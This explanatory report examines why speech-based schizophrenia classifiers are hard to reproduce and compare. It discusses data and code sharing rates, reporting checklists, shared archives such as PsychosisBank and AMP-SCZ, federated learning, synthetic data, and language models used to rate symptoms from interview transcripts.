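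Readers can find some errors with arithmetic alone. In a test of 40 people, each person counts for 2.5 percentage points, so an accuracy of 84 percent is impossible unless it is an average over repeated runs. The drug-trial study, *Measurement of schizophrenia symptoms through speech analysis from PANSS interview recordings*, reports 490 hours of participant speech. Its table lists 825 recordings with an average length of 35.7 minutes, or 491 hours in total, so the 490 hours must cover the whole interviews, including the interviewers' speech. The text gives the average length as 33.5 minutes, but the averages for the five visits combine to 35.7, so 33.5 is probably a mistake.

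Other researchers need the software environment, the full source code and the original data to reproduce a result, according to *Reproducibility of prediction models in health services research*. With only the code, they can still look for leakage by checking whether the program chooses features before it sets the test people aside. They can also run the program without patient data, using random numbers with random labels. A sound analysis of two equal groups should then score about 50 percent on average, and a program that still averages 70 percent over many runs is leaking.

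Researchers can't find mistakes in manual work by reading the code. Annotators cut the interviewers' voices out of the recordings that He and colleagues used, and someone reading the code couldn't tell whether they had missed any. The reader could see that the software split recordings into clips of up to 60 seconds and gave every clip from one recording the same PANSS score. A clip in which a patient talks about hearing voices therefore has the same hallucination score as a clip from the same recording in which the patient talks about breakfast.

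Other researchers can test a trained model on their own patients if it has been shared. *Availability and transparency of artificial intelligence models in radiology* counted a regression model as available if its formula or the weight of each predictor was published. For a neural network, it required the weights and, unless the design was standard, the code to run it. The review also recorded broken links and empty repositories. Testing a shared model can't fully explain its original score, because a poor result on new patients could be due to leakage in the first study or a real difference between the two groups.

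### Features, transcripts and recordings

The Hebrew study of prosody released its feature values but not the voice recordings. Other teams can use those values to retrain the classifier, calculate confidence intervals, and check whether one simple feature performs as well as the classifier.

Sharing features without the recordings can hide a model's weaknesses. Jelić and colleagues' vowel classifier did much worse on the original recordings than on the cleaned clips. Someone who had only the features from the cleaned clips could have reproduced the higher score without finding the drop.

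Outsiders who have only the transcripts can recompute every language measure, look for sentences that belong to the interviewer, and re-rate signs such as derailment, but they can't check the transcripts against what the person said. The Slovene study, for example, counted invented words, although its best speech recogniser got nearly half of the patients' words wrong. Without the audio, nobody can tell whether an invented word came from the patient or from a recognition error.

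With full recordings, other researchers can correct the transcripts, test the silences for traces of the recording room, and have their own clinicians rate the speech. They still can't verify a diagnosis that a psychiatrist based on years of a patient's history, or see which analyses the team tried and dropped.

Some teams release more data for some participants than for others. *Reduced linguistic coherence in psychosis defies semantic similarity accounts* used speech from the Canadian TOPSY project and three datasets from the general population. The scripts are public, and so are the computed measures for the general population. For the patients, other researchers have only the results in the paper, unless they obtain the transcripts and anonymised clinical scores from a named researcher under the ethics committee's conditions.

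The drug-trial study also publishes only group statistics, such as averages and model coefficients, and invites requests for the rest. Its software labeled one speaker as the patient by comparing each speaker's words with the standard interview questions. If it swapped the patient and interviewer in a few recordings, nobody could tell from the averages.

### How often teams share

Most counts of data and code sharing come from other areas of clinical machine learning. Liu, Blake and colleagues (2025), in *Using natural language processing to extract information from clinical text*, reviewed 15 studies that used software to fill patient registries from medical notes. Twelve shared no data, eight shared no source code and 13 shared no trained model. In *Machine and Deep Learning for the Diagnosis, Prognosis, and Treatment*, a review of 153 cervical cancer studies, only 20 studies had freely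 available data and six had available code. *Using machine learning methods to predict all-cause somatic hospitalizations in adults* reports public datasets in 17 percent of studies and code in 15 percent.

There is less evidence for psychiatry. *At the Crossroads Between Psychiatry and Machine Learning* cites a study in which half the papers didn't share software and 36 percent gave no access to data. Schizophrenia speech research probably shares data less often, since 18 of the 22 text, audio and video datasets in the first inventory were private.

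A team that keeps its recordings private to protect patients could still publish its analysis code, which normally contains no patient information.

Researchers often have no plan to share their data. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the silence of sharing data in medical research*, examined 313,990 studies registered on ClinicalTrials.gov. Only 10.3 percent of the lead investigators said they intended to share data on individual participants. The odds of this were 1.6 times higher for studies registered after 2018.

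### What happens when someone asks

Many authors write that their data are "available upon request". *Estimating social bias in data sharing behaviours* found that phrase in 6,798 papers from *PNAS* and the Nature group of journals. Other teams have tested how authors respond to such requests. *Has open data arrived at the British Medical Journal (BMJ)?* contacted authors whose articles from 2009 to 2015 indicated that the data were available. *Data sharing statements* (Archer, Barks and colleagues, 2025) contacted authors who had offered data from clinical studies on request. *A quantitative account of how limited information sharing undermines comprehensive literature syntheses* (Müller, Ficco and colleagues, 2026) counted the requests its team had sent to brain-imaging researchers for the team's own meta-analyses.

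| | Requests | Replies | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMJ study | 38 | 16 (42%) | 6 authors (16%) sent data |
| Archer and colleagues | 419 | 137 (33%) | 43 authors (10%) were able and willing to share |
| Müller and colleagues | 377 | 195 (52%) | 29% of requests produced usable information |

Archer and colleagues report in their abstract that 31 percent of authors ultimately provided access, which is 43 of the 137 who replied. The team asked only whether authors could and would share, and when, and never requested a file. The actual sharing rate would probably be lower than 10 percent.

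Müller and colleagues mostly asked for something easier to share than raw data, such as group results or a clarification of the methods. They also counted a reply as usable if it showed that a study didn't belong in their analysis. Even so, most requests produced nothing. Using the email address printed in the paper lowered the odds of a reply by more than half, perhaps because junior researchers often serve as the contact and then change jobs. Knowing the author personally raised the odds about eightfold. A few authors would share only in exchange for co-authorship or another incentive.

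The replies still let the team add 90 studies to its meta-analyses. But none of the three investigations asked for recordings of psychiatric patients, which authors would probably be less willing to share. If personal contacts matter as much in schizophrenia research, a newcomer who wants to check a result is much less likely to get the data than a friend of the researchers who hold them.

### Why published accuracies can't rank methods

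Suppose paper A reports 88 percent accuracy on 40 people (35 correct) and paper B reports 80 percent on 200 people (160 correct). A review table ranked by accuracy would put A's method first. Wilson's method, which works well for small samples, gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 74 to 95 percent for A and 74 to 85 percent for B. The true difference in accuracy could plausibly be anything from 17 points in favour of A to 7 points in favour of B. If the true accuracy of A's method were 80 percent, it would still classify at least 35 of 40 people correctly about one time in six.

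Larger samples would narrow the confidence intervals but wouldn't make the comparison fair, because the two teams tested different people. If paper A had 30 patients and 10 controls, labeling everyone a patient would be 75 percent accurate, so 88 percent would be a modest gain. If paper B had 100 patients and 100 controls, the same approach would be only 50 percent accurate. Or paper A might have compared long-treated patients with healthy students, while paper B separated first episodes of psychosis from depression. Confidence intervals account only for chance in who was sampled, not for these differences.

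The published scores fill only two of the four cells that a reader needs:

| | Paper A's data | Paper B's data |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 88% | Unknown |
| Method B | Unknown | 80% |

A fair ranking of two methods compares them on the same dataset. If each method has been tested only on its own private dataset, other researchers need either both datasets or one dataset and both programs to make that comparison.

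Testing both methods on the same people also gives a more precise comparison. Suppose methods A and B classify the same 200 people, and A is right for 86 percent of them and B for 80 percent. A is right and B wrong for 16 people, and B is right and A wrong for four. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 1 percent of the time. If they were tested on two separate groups of 200 people, equally good methods would differ by 6 points or more about 11 percent of the time.

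Stein and colleagues compared their language measures with simple counts. Some measures did better than the counts in German, but none did in Russian, so even a fair ranking may hold only for the dataset it came from.

Using the same voice features would remove one of the differences between papers. *Acoustic speech markers for schizophrenia-spectrum disorders* notes that research groups develop their own feature sets, which overlap only partly, so readers can't always compare the results meaningfully. The Dutch team used eGeMAPS, a standard published set, and so did He and colleagues. But teams that use the same features can still differ in their patients, speaking tasks and recording rooms.

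Pooling the scores in a meta-analysis has the same weakness. In *Smart Devices and Multimodal Systems for Mental Health Monitoring*, Caragață, Hnatiuc and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 studies, mostly of depression and anxiety, with accuracies between 78 and 94 percent in controlled settings. The studies differed in sensors, diagnostic criteria and measures of success, and Caragață and colleagues warn that pooling such results can be misleading.

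A team that publishes several papers on one private dataset can rank its own methods. University of Maryland researchers, for example, have used the same 39 people in more than one paper. If they tested two classifiers on identical splits of those people, the comparison would be fair, but nobody else could add a third classifier without access to the recordings.

Outsiders also have to trust that the team tuned the older method as carefully as the new one. A team that reuses the same 39 people for years gradually selects methods that happen to work on them, even if each paper splits the data correctly.

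### What checklists can and can't catch

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that researchers should report when they build or test a clinical prediction model. These include where the data came from, how the sample size was justified, every step in building the model, how many people were in each analysis, performance with confidence intervals, and enough detail for others to run the model.

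Under the TRIPOD+AI checklist, authors should describe the availability of their data and code, but they don't have to release either. A paper can satisfy the item on data by stating that "the recordings are not available". Collins and colleagues describe TRIPOD+AI as reporting guidance and refer readers who want to judge a study's quality to a companion tool.

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) updated that tool. It has 16 questions on how researchers developed a model and 18 on how they tested it, covering the participants, predictors, outcome and analysis. Reviewers can answer yes, probably yes, probably no, no or "no information".

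Several of the questions apply directly to schizophrenia studies:

- Did the team measure the predictors in a similar way for everyone? In the vowel study the answer would probably be no, because it recorded patients and controls in different rooms.
- Did the raters assess the outcome without knowing the predictors? In the drug-trial study they didn't, because the clinician who rated the symptoms had just heard the speech that the software analysed.
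- Is there evidence that the team avoided leakage? For the Maryland severity model the answer would be "no information", because the paper doesn't state whether all of a person's sessions stayed together.

When many answers in a risk-of-bias assessment are "no information", the assessment measures how much authors reported. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* kept the older PROBAST because a full assessment with the new version was expected to find mostly underreporting. *Is it possible to detect suicide risk on social media?* used the new version and had to rate the overall risk of bias in some studies as unclear.

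A thoroughly reported study can still be unsound. Among the studies of hospital admissions, the median paper met 77 percent of the items on the older TRIPOD reporting checklist, but the reviewers judged 64 percent of the studies they assessed to be at high risk of bias, using the older PROBAST risk-of-bias tool.

Both checklists depend on what authors write, so they can miss errors that only someone with the data could find. For example, a team might report in good faith that it split its data by person, unaware that one patient had enrolled twice under different numbers. That patient's voice could then appear in both the training and the test data, and the paper would still pass both checklists. A paper with a mistyped PANSS score or a transcript that still contains the interviewer's words would pass as well.

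Moons and colleagues also separate bias from imprecision, which comes from testing a model on few people. A small study can therefore be rated at low risk of bias and still have a wide confidence interval.

### Open software and closed platforms

A paper may describe its analysis completely and still depend on a program that nobody outside a company can inspect. Several companies sell phone, tablet and web platforms that record speech and calculate features, often with closed code. Small choices in that code can change the results. A program that counts every silence over a quarter of a second as a pause will usually report a shorter average pause than one that starts at half a second. Researchers who don't know the cutoff can't reproduce the average or compare it with another study's. *Nine quick tips for trustworthy machine learning in the biomedical sciences* adds that proprietary software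 excludes people without a licence.

The drug-trial researchers were more open. They used OpenWillis, a free software library whose code anyone can read, and published their own analysis code. They give the version of the function that calculates speech features as 3.0 in the text but 2.0 in a note under a table. The published code might show which one they used.

The researchers used a closed commercial service, Amazon Transcribe, for one step, transcribing the audio, although OpenWillis also offers open alternatives. They checked its transcripts of excerpts from mock interviews and found few errors. Disorganised speech from real patients, recorded on a poor microphone at varying distances, is probably much harder to transcribe.

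That study's 11 authors all had ties to companies with an interest in the result. Five were affiliated with Brooklyn Health, which developed OpenWillis and benefits when others adopt it. Two worked for Signant Health, which makes the recording platform, and four for Karuna Therapeutics, the trial's sponsor. The companies also funded the work, and Karuna had a role in the decision to publish. The authors disclosed all of this, and readers can inspect the code for signs of favouritism, but nobody outside the companies can run it on the same recordings without permission.

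Teams using the same published software can still choose different settings. *A software pipeline for systematizing machine learning of speech data* (2025) argues that researchers should share their preprocessing and model settings as well as their data. The paper tests its open pipeline by replicating three studies that detect depression, mild cognitive impairment and aphasia from speech.

Hosted language models also make results harder to check. The Slovene team cleaned its transcripts with GPT-4o, and Chen, Horga and Escola scored symptoms with o3-mini. These models run on a company's computers, and the company can change or withdraw them. After that, even the original team can't repeat the step, although it still has the recordings. A model may also give slightly different answers to the same request on different days.

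Researchers can reduce the problem by recording the exact model version, date, instructions and settings, and by saving every output. But with private data they may not be able to publish those outputs, since a cleaned transcript is still a patient's speech. A model with downloadable weights is better for reproducibility because researchers can keep a copy and run the same version years later.

### Repeating the study with new patients

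When data are private, another team can still replicate a study by recruiting its own patients and checking whether the result holds. This is a tougher test than rerunning the original analysis, which could exactly reproduce a flawed number. *Machine learning algorithms and software tools for early detection and prognosis* (Singhal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a published protocol for recording Chinese speakers and using their speech to classify schizophrenia spectrum disorders, track them over time and estimate their severity.

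Repeating a study with new participants could take years, whereas rerunning a shared analysis might take a few days. Measuring balanced accuracy to within about 5 percentage points takes roughly 175 patients and 175 controls. The clinic in London, Ontario, recruited about four people a month, so recruitment at that pace would take more than seven years. If each PANSS interview lasted 39 minutes, as in the drug trial, a trained rater would spend 114 hours interviewing the patients. At up to 50 Canadian dollars each, payments to participants could reach 17,500 dollars, before salaries and transcription. Several clinics could share the work, but each would need its own ethics approval.

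Companies with large trial programmes can replicate their own findings more easily. Worthington's *Measurement of schizophrenia symptoms through speech phenotyping from PANSS recordings* analyses 3,482 interviews from three trials, about 1,984 hours of audio. Again, patients with more positive symptoms spoke more and paused for less time, and patients with more negative symptoms did the opposite. But one of these trials also supplied the first study's 825 interviews, and the summary combines all three trials. The old interviews could make up nearly a quarter of the total, so the two studies agree partly because they share data. Separate results for the two new trials would be better evidence.

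A new study can show that a result doesn't hold up but not show why. The original team could help by running the new team's program on its own data and sending back only the scores, without releasing any recordings. Signant Health did something similar when it ran Brooklyn Health's software on the drug-trial interviews.

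## How far do shared data and substitutes for them solve the problem?

Small, private datasets cause four problems. There are too few patients to train or test a model well (size), outsiders can't get the data (access), ratings of individual symptoms are scarce (labels), and researchers can't compare methods on the same patients (comparison). Sharing data or using a substitute can ease all four problems for speech, but none of the approaches below solves them completely.

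| Route | Size | Access | Labels | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech archive for approved members | Slight help | Helps | Helps if ratings come with the speech | Helps |
| Large programme with many sites | Helps | Helps approved institutions | Helps | Helps |
| Archive of drug trials | Helps | Helps, on the archive's own computer | Helps | Helps, but not for speech |
| Federated learning (hospitals train one model together and keep their data) | Helps | Outsiders still can't see the data | No help | Helps if hospitals return test results |
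| Synthetic data | No help | Slight help | No help | No help |
| Language models without task training | Helps with training, not with testing | No help | Slight help | No help |

### Speech archives

PsychosisBank is the part of TalkBank that holds speech from people with psychosis. The DISCOURSE consortium organises it and has agreed on one speaking protocol so that teams can combine recordings from different countries and languages. PsychosisBank's first dataset comes from London, Ontario, where Cho and colleagues recorded 109 patients and 60 controls and invited everyone back a year later.

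The protocol asks participants about their lives and has them describe pictures, report a dream and tell a story from six drawings. At the end they read a one-page story aloud and retell it from memory. Everyone reads the same page, so users of the data can compare a speech recogniser's output with the printed text and measure how many more errors it makes with patients. Users also get the audio, so they can transcribe it again when better software appears.

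The speech comes with ratings of ten PANSS items, scores for disordered thought and language, and records of drug doses and of relapses over the following year. Researchers can therefore study individual symptoms as well as the difference between patients and controls.

Outsiders can also look for weaknesses in shared data. Cho and colleagues' two groups differ by more than one standard deviation in education and in parents' social class, although the controls are described as demographically matched and the average ages are less than half a year apart. By Schnack and Kahn's formula, education scores alone would be enough to classify about 71 percent of people correctly in two groups of equal size. A team that reports 75 percent accuracy from speech on these data would have to show that its model detects more than differences in education.

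With 109 patients and 60 controls, the margin of error on a balanced accuracy of 65 percent is about 7.5 points either way. That is narrower than the 12 points for a typical dataset of 30 patients and 30 controls, but still wide.

Researchers must join PsychosisBank, and a consortium committee approves access and refuses commercial uses. It is less clear how much data members receive. The paper counts 169 participants, but *PsychosisBank English Palaniyappan Discourse-UWO Corpus* listed 146 in August 2026. Some recordings may not have been uploaded yet, or some participants may not have agreed to share theirs.

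Sources also conflict on whether members may analyze the transcripts. In July 2026, the home page of TalkBank's *PsychosisBank* carried a notice that staff were still checking the transcripts, and that members could use them for browsing but "not yet for any analysis". Yet Cho and colleagues had already checked their transcripts against the audio, and they invite others to train and test models on them. The dataset's page also offers the transcripts for download. The notice may be out of date, or TalkBank may have written it for the archive as a whole. A member should get written confirmation before publishing an analysis.

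Some entries in the archive are placeholders. *PsychosisBank English Tang Corpus* (Tang, 2024) lists 72 participants from a New York study with a planned enrolment of up to 270 people with psychosis. The data are not yet public, and Tang asks anyone who has received a copy to erase it.

A small British corpus, *DAIS-C* (Discussing Abstract Ideas in Schizophrenia Corpus), has the most open terms, since anyone can download it from the UK Data Service. It contains interviews with 15 people with schizophrenia and 14 without. The participants discussed abstract ideas, which probably reveals less about their lives than an account of how they became ill would. The transcripts are detailed and include the interviewer's words, so they suit close study of coherence in conversation.

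Small shared datasets can't show which classifier is better. With 29 people, a balanced accuracy of 65 percent has a margin of error of about 17 points, so the same model could score 48 or 82 percent by chance.

### AMP-SCZ

AMP-SCZ started recruiting in June 2022 and has enrolled far more people than any speech archive. *Qualification Plan for PSYCHS as a ClinRO*, by Woods and Mourgues, reports 2,034 people at clinical high risk and 652 controls from 43 sites on five continents. The project follows them for two years with interviews, cognitive tests, brain scans, EEG, blood samples and phone data.

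All AMP-SCZ sites follow the same written procedures. *Standard Operating Procedures for Language Sample Acquisition* (2024) sets out how to record free speech from about 2,500 participants when they join and again two months later. The procedures, described by Bilgrami and colleagues, cover how interviewers get people talking and how they record sound and face together, in the clinic or over a video link. Staff also check the data almost as soon as they arrive, according to Billah, Cho and colleagues in *Enabling FAIR data stewardship in complex international multi-site studies*, so a participant can repeat a session that went wrong, which isn't possible when an archive receives finished datasets.

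No participant had a psychotic disorder when they joined the project, and it excludes people who have taken more than a small amount of antipsychotic medication. The recordings therefore can't replace the usual samples of patients with schizophrenia. They are most useful for predicting who will become ill, a task for which earlier speech studies had very few cases.

How far the AMP SCZ data solve the problem depends on how many participants develop psychosis. Corcoran's *Accelerating Medicines Partnership® Schizophrenia (AMP® SCZ) Overview* puts the number at 61 by early 2025. Only 676 people had reached the 12-month visit by then, so the number has almost certainly risen. Psychiatric News' *Session Spotlight* (2025) reports that 15 to 25 percent of people at high risk go on to develop psychosis, which would be about 300 to 500 of the participants.

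If a model recognises 70 percent of future patients, the margin of error on an estimate of that figure is about 11.5 points either way with 61 cases and 4.5 with 400. Bedi and colleagues had five cases. A team that held back a fifth of 400 cases for a final test would have only 80, and a margin of 10 points.

AMP-SCZ publishes its data in stages through the NIMH archive. The project's *For Scientists* lists Release 1.0, from November 2023, with 430 people, and Release 2.0, from June 2024, with 1,048. Release 3.0 has baseline data on 1,642 high-risk people and 519 controls, the sample described in *Baseline Clinical Characterization of Participants in the Accelerating Medicines Partnership Schizophrenia Program*. The language-model study that Zhu and colleagues published in July 2026 still used Release 3.0.

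NIMH's *Accelerating Medicines Partnership® Schizophrenia* states that all participants have passed the two-month visit, so the project has finished collecting its two planned rounds of free speech. The outcomes are still missing, and NIMH's *Single Source* (2026) gives June 2027 as the earliest date for the full dataset. It also sets aside 5 million dollars for the centre that processes the data, or about 1,900 dollars per participant, in addition to what the sites have spent on collection.

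Researchers can download much less speech than was recorded. The description of Release 2.0 lists transcripts of open interviews, with identifying details removed, and does not mention audio. Transcribers typed up only the first 30 minutes of the longer symptom interview. Woods and Mourgues put the screening version of that interview at 60 to 90 minutes, and people with more symptoms take longer. In Zhu and colleagues' sample, the transcribed part covered an average of 7.2 of the 15 symptoms for high-risk participants and 13 for controls, so the transcripts are least complete for the people with the most symptoms.

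These English transcripts came from 373 people, about a sixth of the 2,161 in Release 3.0. An analysis of Release 2.0 found that editors had blanked out only 0.17 percent of the words to remove identifying details.

The ratings come from a new interview called PSYCHS, which AMP-SCZ developed by combining two older ones. Evidence on its quality is still limited. In preliminary results from Woods and Mourgues, PSYCHS and one of the older interviews gave the same category for 18 of 20 people.

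Carrie Bearden, who leads one of AMP-SCZ's two recruiting networks, told Psychiatric News that the project's data will be publicly available, but in the terms used here they are restricted. NIMH Data Archive's *Data Use Certification* (2026) requires both the researcher and their institution to sign. Users may not try to identify anyone or share the data with people outside the agreement. They must report a breach within 24 hours and destroy their copies when their project ends. A researcher who moves to another university must apply again.

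Since 4 April 2025, NIH has barred institutions in China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from its controlled-access archives, according to its *Implementation Update*. Fierce Biotech's *NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases* reports that the ban covers archives with mental health data and ended projects that were under way. Corcoran's list of AMP-SCZ sites includes the Shanghai Mental Health Center and the University of Hong Kong. Researchers there presumably keep their own recordings, but they can't download the combined dataset their participants contributed to.

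### Archives of drug trials

YODA, the Yale archive which supplied the data for the remission studies, gives researchers detailed symptom ratings for a large number of patients. Hieronymus and colleagues received data from 19 placebo-controlled trials of two antipsychotics and from three trials without a placebo group. They couldn't use one of the placebo-controlled trials because it had no PANSS ratings. They compared the files with the original study reports and with documents from American and European drug regulators, and found no major inconsistencies. Their code is public and they list the trials they used, so another team can apply for the same data and rerun the analysis, which few speech studies allow.

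Researchers work on YODA's data by logging in to a remote computer. This protects patients because no copies leave the archive, but the computer had limited software and processing power. Hieronymus and colleagues therefore couldn't retune their models in every round of testing, which caused the small leak in their analysis. They also had to drop a useful check, comparing their chosen predictors with random sets of the same size.

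One proposal is for archives to allow offline work under strict rules, as the National Institutes of Health does, or to let researchers pay for more computing power. Vivli, another archive of clinical trials, already sells extra capacity. YODA now works with Vivli, and researchers could combine YODA's trials with trials of three more antipsychotics (aripiprazole, lurasidone and olanzapine). That would give a better test than the earlier studies, whose trials all came from one company.

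A bigger sample doesn't fix problems within the trials, such as missing ratings. Of the 6,689 people who entered the 18 placebo-controlled trials, 31 percent had no rating after about four weeks (39 percent in the placebo groups and 28 percent in the drug groups). A model learns only from the people who stayed, and they may differ from those who left. Chekroud and colleagues had found that pooling trials did not improve predictions. None of the predictors in either study came from speech, so these archives can't help speech research unless companies add their interview recordings.

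### When everyone uses the same data

Many teams will use a dataset that is easy to get, and several already use AMP-SCZ. *Relationship among Sleep Disturbance, Stress, and Suicidal Ideation* analysed Release 2.0. Zhu and colleagues and Chen, Horga and Escola both ran language models on AMP-SCZ interviews. *External validation and refinement of the Psychosis Polyrisk Score* used Release 3.0 to test a risk score developed on a different dataset, EU-GEI. This kind of comparison would not be possible if the data were private.

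The best published score on a popular dataset will gradually rise above the method's true accuracy. Suppose 100 teams each try a method with a true accuracy of 65 percent on the same 169 people. If their errors are unrelated, the best method should score about 74 percent by luck. On 2,161 people, it would score about 68 percent. Real methods tend to make similar mistakes, so the effect would be smaller, but it grows as teams copy what worked in earlier papers. The methods may also come to depend on one clinic's microphones, interviewers or patients.

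A dataset's owners can prevent much of this by holding back a group of patients and scoring each team's finished model on them once. The depression-scan competition did something similar. AMP-SCZ releases its data in stages, and Release 3.0 has about 1,100 more people than Release 2.0, so a team could also develop its model on the older release and test it once on the added people.

The NIMH archive also requires users to register every analysis they publish, whether the result is positive or negative. Readers can then see how often other teams have used the same participants' data, but they can't see unpublished attempts.

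Companies also train language models on huge amounts of internet text, which may include openly available transcripts. A model trained on a test transcript, perhaps with the diagnosis beside it, has an unfair advantage on that test. Transcripts in restricted archives are less likely to be included in the training data.

### Sending the model to the data

In federated learning, hospitals train a shared model without pooling their records. A coordinator sends each hospital the same starting model. Each hospital trains it on its own patients and sends back only the changed weights, the numbers that determine the model's answers. The coordinator averages the weights, giving larger hospitals more influence, and sends out the new version. They repeat this many times. For K hospitals with n₁ to n_K patients and N patients in total, the new value of a weight is

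w = (n₁ / N) × w₁ + (n₂ / N) × w₂ + … + (n_K / N) × w_K

Suppose three hospitals have 30, 60 and 110 patients, and their local training gives pause length weights of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5 respectively. The shared weight is (30 × 0.9 + 60 × 0.4 + 110 × 0.5) / 200, or 0.53, and it is calculated without any recording leaving its hospital.

If the hospitals have similar patients, a federated model should come close to one trained on all the records together. Studies that pooled their data therefore show roughly what to expect. Hieronymus and colleagues tested a model on each of 18 trials after training it on the other 17. In 16 cases, the accuracy was within the range expected for test patients drawn at random from the whole pool. Differences between those trials therefore had little effect on accuracy, though the trials shared a sponsor and a rating scale. In contrast, the voice models that Parola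 and colleagues trained on several languages did no better than chance, and federated training would not have fixed that.

Averaging can also cancel out useful signals. The Spanish study in which patients used more first-person pronouns than controls cites an earlier study in which they used fewer. If two equally large hospitals learned weights of 0.6 and −0.6 for pronouns, the shared weight would be zero, and the model would lose a feature that was useful at both hospitals. Hospitals can avoid this by keeping some weights of their own, but then they no longer share a single model. A clinic that recorded only patients would cause another problem, because its model could score perfectly in local training by labelling everyone a patient.

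Weights can reveal private information too. If a model has one weight for every word, and a hospital's update changes the weight for the name of a small village, the coordinator learns that one of the hospital's patients mentioned that village. Hospitals can use encryption that lets the coordinator see only the combined update, or add random noise to their weights. The noise has to be large enough to hide one person, so it harms the model most when there are few patients, as in most speech datasets.

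The drug-trial team ran its software on the recording company's servers, which showed that a company may let outsiders process recordings it won't release. This wasn't federated learning, because only one organisation held the data and no model moved between sites.

A simpler first step would be for hospitals to test each other's finished models and send back only the performance scores. Any hospital with PANSS-rated interviews could do this with the models that He and colleagues have published.

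### Synthetic patients

Synthetic data come from a program that has learned the patterns in real records and produces new ones that look similar. These records don't provide as much evidence as the same number of real ones, but they appeal to teams with 30 patients because the program can produce 10,000 more in minutes.

Suppose 30 patients have an average pause of 1.2 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds. The uncertainty in that average (its standard error) is 0.5 / √30, or 0.09 seconds. If a program uses these numbers to generate 10,000 synthetic patients, their average will be very close to 1.2, and a naive calculation will give a standard error of 0.005 seconds. But if the true average among all patients is 1.4 seconds, the synthetic patients will still average about 1.2. Generating more of them makes the estimate look more precise without correcting the error in the original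 sample.

The program also can't produce a kind of patient missing from its training data. If 5 percent of patients have a certain way of speaking, a sample of 30 has a 21 percent chance of including none of them. If it includes one, every synthetic example of that way of speaking will be a variation on that person.

A general-purpose language model could simulate interviews with patients outside the sample, since its training data includes other text about schizophrenia. Such interviews would probably contain textbook symptoms more often than real ones do. A classifier trained on them might learn to recognise descriptions of schizophrenia rather than the way patients talk. Researchers would need interviews with real patients to check whether this had happened.

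Testing on synthetic patients is worse than training on them, because the score then measures only how well the classifier has learned the patterns of the program that generated the patients. If that program was trained on data that included the test group, even a test on real patients is affected by leakage.

Synthetic data have good uses. A team can add background noise to real recordings or imitate a different microphone, keeping the same labels. This teaches a model to ignore differences in recording conditions, although it adds no patients. A hospital can also release artificial records in the same format as its private ones, so that outsiders can write and check their code before the hospital runs it on the real data. If the hospital has data from only a few patients, it must check that the program generating the artificial records hasn't copied a real patient's story.

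Simulation is also valuable for studying methods, because researchers know the right answer. Hieronymus and colleagues generated 3,300 datasets with between 250 and 25,000 cases and calculated the best possible accuracy for each. With 1,600 training cases and very weak predictors, cutting the number of useless predictors from 450 to 150 raised a model's accuracy from 41 to 57 percent of that limit. A small team could use this kind of simulation to decide how many predictors its sample can support.

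### Language models without task training

Language models that rate interviews from written instructions alone (zero-shot use) are the most promising answer to small samples, because researchers need patients only to test the model.

Zhu and colleagues used 11 models to score up to 15 symptoms in each AMP-SCZ interview, then used the scores to decide whether the person met the criteria for clinical high risk. The best model, Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, classified 80 percent of 556 visits correctly, with a sensitivity of 93 percent and a specificity of 58 percent. Labeling every visit "high risk" would have been correct about 63 percent of the time, because that share of visits met the criteria.

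The low specificity partly follows from the criteria, because one sufficiently strong and frequent symptom is enough to meet them. A model can therefore be accurate on each symptom and still misclassify many healthy people. If it wrongly flags 4 percent of symptoms, and a healthy person answers questions on 13 of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.96¹³, or 41 percent.

In practice, most of the model's positive results could be wrong. Woods and Mourgues estimate that 19.2 percent of young people who seek psychiatric care are at clinical high risk. If the model's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, about 35 percent of the people it flagged in this group would be at high risk. In the general young population, where the estimate is 1.7 percent, about 4 percent of those flagged would be. Zhu and colleagues see the model as a first screen before a clinician's assessment.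 They expect it to be less accurate in clinics, where people who are not at high risk have other illnesses.

The model also recognised symptoms less often at the Hartford site than in Melbourne, by 38 percentage points (confidence interval 11 to 66). Interviewers may have asked questions differently, or the patients may have differed. Skipping the training stage removes the risk of overfitting to one clinic's patients, but the model can still perform poorly at another clinic.

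Language barriers may matter less when models analyse text than when they analyse the sound of the voice. Chen, Horga and Escola gave o3-mini transcripts in Spanish, Korean and several other languages with the same English instructions. Agreement with clinicians (ICC) was 0.70 on semi-structured interviews, compared with 0.73 in English, and 0.63 on open interviews, compared with 0.42 in English. These figures use the more generous form of the ICC, but they can still be fairly compared between languages. Only 129 transcripts were in languages other than English, and most of those were in Spanish or Korean.

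#### Choosing the instructions

Written instructions for a model can overfit as well. Chen, Horga and Escola found that harmless-looking changes in wording could strongly change the scores. Their model couldn't reliably list the 24 items of the BPRS until they gave it the full manual. Zhu and colleagues added example cases from a clinical manual to the instructions, but this did not improve the ratings, and the models sometimes attributed symptoms from the examples to the participant.

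If a team tries 20 versions of the instructions and reports the one that agrees best with the clinicians, it has tuned on its test patients. A small team therefore still has to split its sample between tuning and testing.

The size of the test group still matters just as much. The plain correlation between o3-mini's total scores and the clinicians' was 0.58 on 374 interviews, which gives a confidence interval of about 0.51 to 0.64 if we treat the interviews as independent. With 30 interviews, the interval would be 0.28 to 0.78, too wide for a team to tell a useful tool from a poor one.

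#### Saving clinicians' time

Language models may save raters time even if they can't replace them. Llama also wrote a short summary of what each participant had reported about each symptom. Two experts rated a random tenth of the symptoms from these summaries alone, and their severity scores correlated at 0.86 with those of the researchers who had interviewed the participants. A clinician might rate many more interviews by reading summaries first.

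In 2.7 percent of the summaries, however, the model invented something that affected the score, usually that a symptom was distressing when the person hadn't said so. If clinicians used such summaries to label new training data, the invented details would become part of the labels.

Models newer than Llama 3.3 (December 2024) and o3-mini (January 2025) may do better, but they would still be limited by what a transcript contains. In two of the 15 cases where Llama's ratings differed most from the researchers', experts judged Llama's rating correct for the transcript, presumably because the researchers had used information that wasn't in the transcript.

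#### Where the patients' words go

Researchers who use a model on a company's servers have to send patients' words to that company. Chen, Horga and Escola sent their transcripts to OpenAI through its API, while Zhu and colleagues ran downloadable models on their own computers, partly to avoid sending sensitive interviews to an outside company.

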